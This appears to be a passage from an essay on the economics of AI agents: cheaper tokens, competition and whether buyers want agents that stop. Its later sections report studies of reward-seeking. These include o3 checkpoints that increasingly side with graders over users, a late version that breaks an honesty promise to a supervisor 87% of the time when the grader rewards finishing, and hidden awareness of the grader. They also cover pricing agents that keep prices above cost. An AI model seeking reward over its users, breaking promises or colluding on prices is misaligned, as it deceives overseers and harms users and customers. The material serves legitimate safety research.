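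A buyer like this judges an agent by its cost per adequate result. At the old price, the bounded agent in the example costs $1,200 for 1,000 jobs and completes 900 of them, or $1.33 per success. The searching agent costs $2.11 per success. The tenfold price cut divides both figures by ten, so a manager who compares agents only by this measure would still choose the bounded one. That would be a mistake if each of the searching agent's 50 extra successes is worth $10, but it is an easy one to make when the token bill is more visible than the value of the work.

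Buyers have a better reason to stop searching when a task is saturated. If the bounded agent succeeded 94.5 percent of the time, the extra search would be worth only 5 cents. It would still cost 8 cents after the price cut, so stopping would remain the right choice. Translation may already be like this for many buyers, since they mostly use weak models for it.

Total bills can also grow while tokens get cheaper, as they did for Vercel's customers in 2026. A finance department that sees the total rise may impose spending limits even though each job costs less. But this would limit the agent's spending without limiting its ambition. A lower effort setting makes an agent do less work on its objective, but it doesn't define which result is good enough or which actions are off limits.

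So the evidence on demand for bounded agents is indirect. Marketplaces record which models customers choose and how much they pay. A customer who moves from Claude to DeepSeek, or uses a router to find the cheapest adequate model, may still run that model in an agent that never stops. To measure demand directly, a seller could offer the same agent at the same price with and without a stopping rule, and see which version customers choose and whether their choices change after a price cut. Prices have fallen and effort settings exist, but until someone reports such a test, any claim that buyers will respond by accepting or rejecting bounded agents rests on reasoning like the $10 example.

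### When buyers want it to keep going

Cheap tokens encourage repeated attempts. Suppose a buyer runs several copies of an agent on a $10 job at once. Each copy has an even chance of success, whatever happens to the others, and a test shows which copies succeeded. The buyer needs only one success, so an *n*th copy helps only if it succeeds and all the others fail. It is worth adding as long as

$10 × 0.5*ⁿ* > cost of running one copy.

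At $1 a copy, the buyer should run three. At 10 cents, the buyer should run six.

Each copy can still be a bounded agent that stops after one attempt, but the buyer depends more on the test as the number of attempts grows. Suppose the test wrongly passes 1 percent of bad answers and the agent can't do the job at all. The chance that the buyer ends up with a bad answer that passed is 3 percent with three attempts and 63 percent with 100. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to cheat, because with enough attempts a bad answer will pass by luck.

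Price cuts have also changed when it is worth stopping a long-running agent, which rereads its stored history at every step. Excluding new text and output, a step with 200,000 tokens of history cost 20 cents on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 2 cents by the end of September on GPT-6.1 Sol, which performs at a similar level according to Woolf. If each further step has a 1 percent chance of finding an improvement worth $10, it is worth 10 cents on average, so a careful buyer would have stopped the agent in June but let it continue in September.

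The buyer could still set a threshold, and a shopkeeper whose page is fast enough might well do so, but no fixed level is enough for people whose income depends on beating someone else.

### Buyers who compete with each other

Suppose two companies are fighting a lawsuit over $100,000. Each uses AI agents to search for precedents and test arguments, and its chance of winning equals its share of their total research. In this standard economic model of a contest, each side does best to spend a quarter of the prize, or $25,000. Each wins half the time and comes out $25,000 ahead on average.

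If tokens then become ten times cheaper, both sides still spend $25,000. They buy ten times as much research, and neither improves its chances. If one company alone kept its old amount of research, it would pay only $2,500, but it would win one time in 11 and come out only about $6,600 ahead on average. Both would gain from an agreement to stop at the old level, since each would still win half the time and would save $22,500, but either would be worse off stopping alone.

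Real lawsuits have natural limits, because judges read only so much and the best argument may turn up early. The result is stronger where a small advantage is always worth having, as in financial trading. Cheap tokens save these buyers no money, and a bounded agent puts them at a disadvantage unless their rivals accept the same bounds.

Shops that compete on price are in a similar position. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated markets in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Conventional pricing programs usually end up charging close to cost, but those that learn only from their own profits needed 100,000 to 10 million rounds to get there. Language model agents adapted faster and earned more by undercutting these programs while the programs were still learning. This advantage largely disappeared against programs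 that used the rival's price to work out what they would have earned at every other price.

Bichler and colleagues argue that sellers will adopt language-model agents only if they do well against conventional programs. The agents must also earn enough to cover their token costs, since asking a language model for a price costs much more than running one step of a conventional program. As token prices fall, sellers can therefore gain from using agents for a wider range of goods.

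The cost of tokens may also influence what kind of agent sellers use. In simulations, Bichler and colleagues tested a money-saving design in which agents drew up a pricing plan only every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards cost. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every round could keep prices well above cost, and some combinations of agents came close to the monopoly price. Cheaper tokens would make agents that reprice every round affordable for more goods. Because the two kinds of agent also differed in what they saw, acting more often may not be what raised prices. Still, customers could pay higher prices because sellers' agents maximize, even if the sellers themselves would be satisfied with less.

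### What training rewards

Developers train agents largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more common. The price customers pay per token usually doesn't affect the score. Developers in a price war still have to show that their agents complete tasks, so they have reason to reward results whether a million tokens sells for $10 or 10 cents.

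This can spread habits that nobody chose to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation (after the scientist George Price), describes how it happens. For a trait that one can recognize from the model's answers, the change in how common it is after a training step is

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. Suppose 20 percent of an agent's attempts continue after the target is met, and these score slightly better than the rest. If a training step makes them 1.4 times as likely and the others 0.9 times as likely, their share rises to 28 percent. The covariance of *s* and *ω* is 0.08, equal to that 8-point rise. If continuing were unrelated to the score, the covariance would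 be zero and the share would stay at 20 percent.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, and it was rewarded only for correct answers. The equation closely tracked how strongly wrong hints could pull the model towards wrong answers as training progressed. This supports the mechanism, but a small model that takes hints is very different from an agent that won't stop. Whether persistence spreads in commercial agents depends on whether it raises their scores, and developers could measure that in their own training runs.

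#### Do models learn to please the grader?

A model might also learn to aim at the score itself. Meinke distinguishes reward hacking from this reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. The boat-racing agent hacked its reward without such reasoning. A coding model that decides not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice is still seeking reward, even though it hasn't hacked anything.

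Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that serves its user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attribute to graders, then graders influence the model more than users do.

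The researchers first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one particular party. In a test on short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 that the company had saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

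Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it had seen any of the documents. Learning that the grader valued honesty changed its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also compared two versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. On average, the ordinary version shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, while a version trained in reward hacking shifted 86 points.

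OpenAI hadn't given these versions of o3 any safety training, so they may differ a lot from the model it sold. Most of the tests involved programming, where graders are especially easy for a model to notice. Højmark and colleagues also couldn't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents made one party more persuasive.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but found no such effect. The study was a training-course project, and Olmo 3 may have had much less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, the finding counts against assuming that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

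#### More varied training

Differences between training runs might explain why one model learns to seek reward and another doesn't. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes tests of the framework on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

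An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, gives a simple version of the reasoning. A model's expected reward on a task is

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *s*,

where *p* is the chance that it reasons about the reward, *r* is its average score when it does, and *s* is its average score when it relies on skills specific to that task. If *r* starts out higher, training raises *p*. With one kind of task, the specific skills may catch up before this reasoning has become common. With 1,000 kinds, each specific skill helps with only one of them, while a habit of asking what the grader wants could help with all 1,000. In the post's simulations, the rarer this habit was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it took over.

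The post calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, such as that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that the two kinds of skill are independent. It proposes testing these assumptions with experiments on real models.

If the prediction is right, commercial competition could encourage reward-seeking even if token prices stayed the same, because a developer that wants to sell agents to accountants, lawyers and shops as well as programmers has to train them on more kinds of work. Price competition in programming might also push developers into those other fields sooner, though this is speculative.

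#### Wanting a high score is not the same as wanting no limit

A reward-seeker isn't necessarily the kind of maximizing agent that most worries safety researchers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on its current task. If the grader gives full marks for a page that loads in under two seconds, such an agent gains nothing by making the page faster once it loads in 1.9. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 percent of the time once it had learned that the grader valued honesty. So developers could probably train agents to stop by using graders that reward stopping. But an agent may behave differently when it thinks that nobody is grading it or that the grader won't notice.

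Some training tasks have no maximum score, though. The start-up E.env's sales page, *Environments for intelligence that adapts*, advertises training tasks based on real financial markets. It says their advantage is that markets never "saturate", because successful trading makes them more efficient and yesterday's strategy stops working. An agent trained on such tasks would have no score at which stopping was best. The page, which has a waiting list, shows only that the company expects developers to want these tasks. But developers need hard tasks once their models have mastered the easy ones, and tasks with no maximum score will always be hard enough.

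Price competition could also have the opposite effect. A developer that wants cheaper answers can penalize long reasoning during training, a penalty that *Physics of RL* leaves out. Thinking about the grader takes tokens, so the penalty might discourage it, or might only stop the model from writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned.

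Developers may be able to train some restraint into models at little cost. OpenAI added a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model became more open to correction and did better on tests of reward hacking and deception. Behaviour that seemed unrelated to the added data also improved, even when that data covered a single field. If this holds up in commercial models, a developer with thin margins could afford it. But an agent that accepts correction may still keep working until someone corrects it, so a buyer who leaves one running for days would also need a stopping rule.
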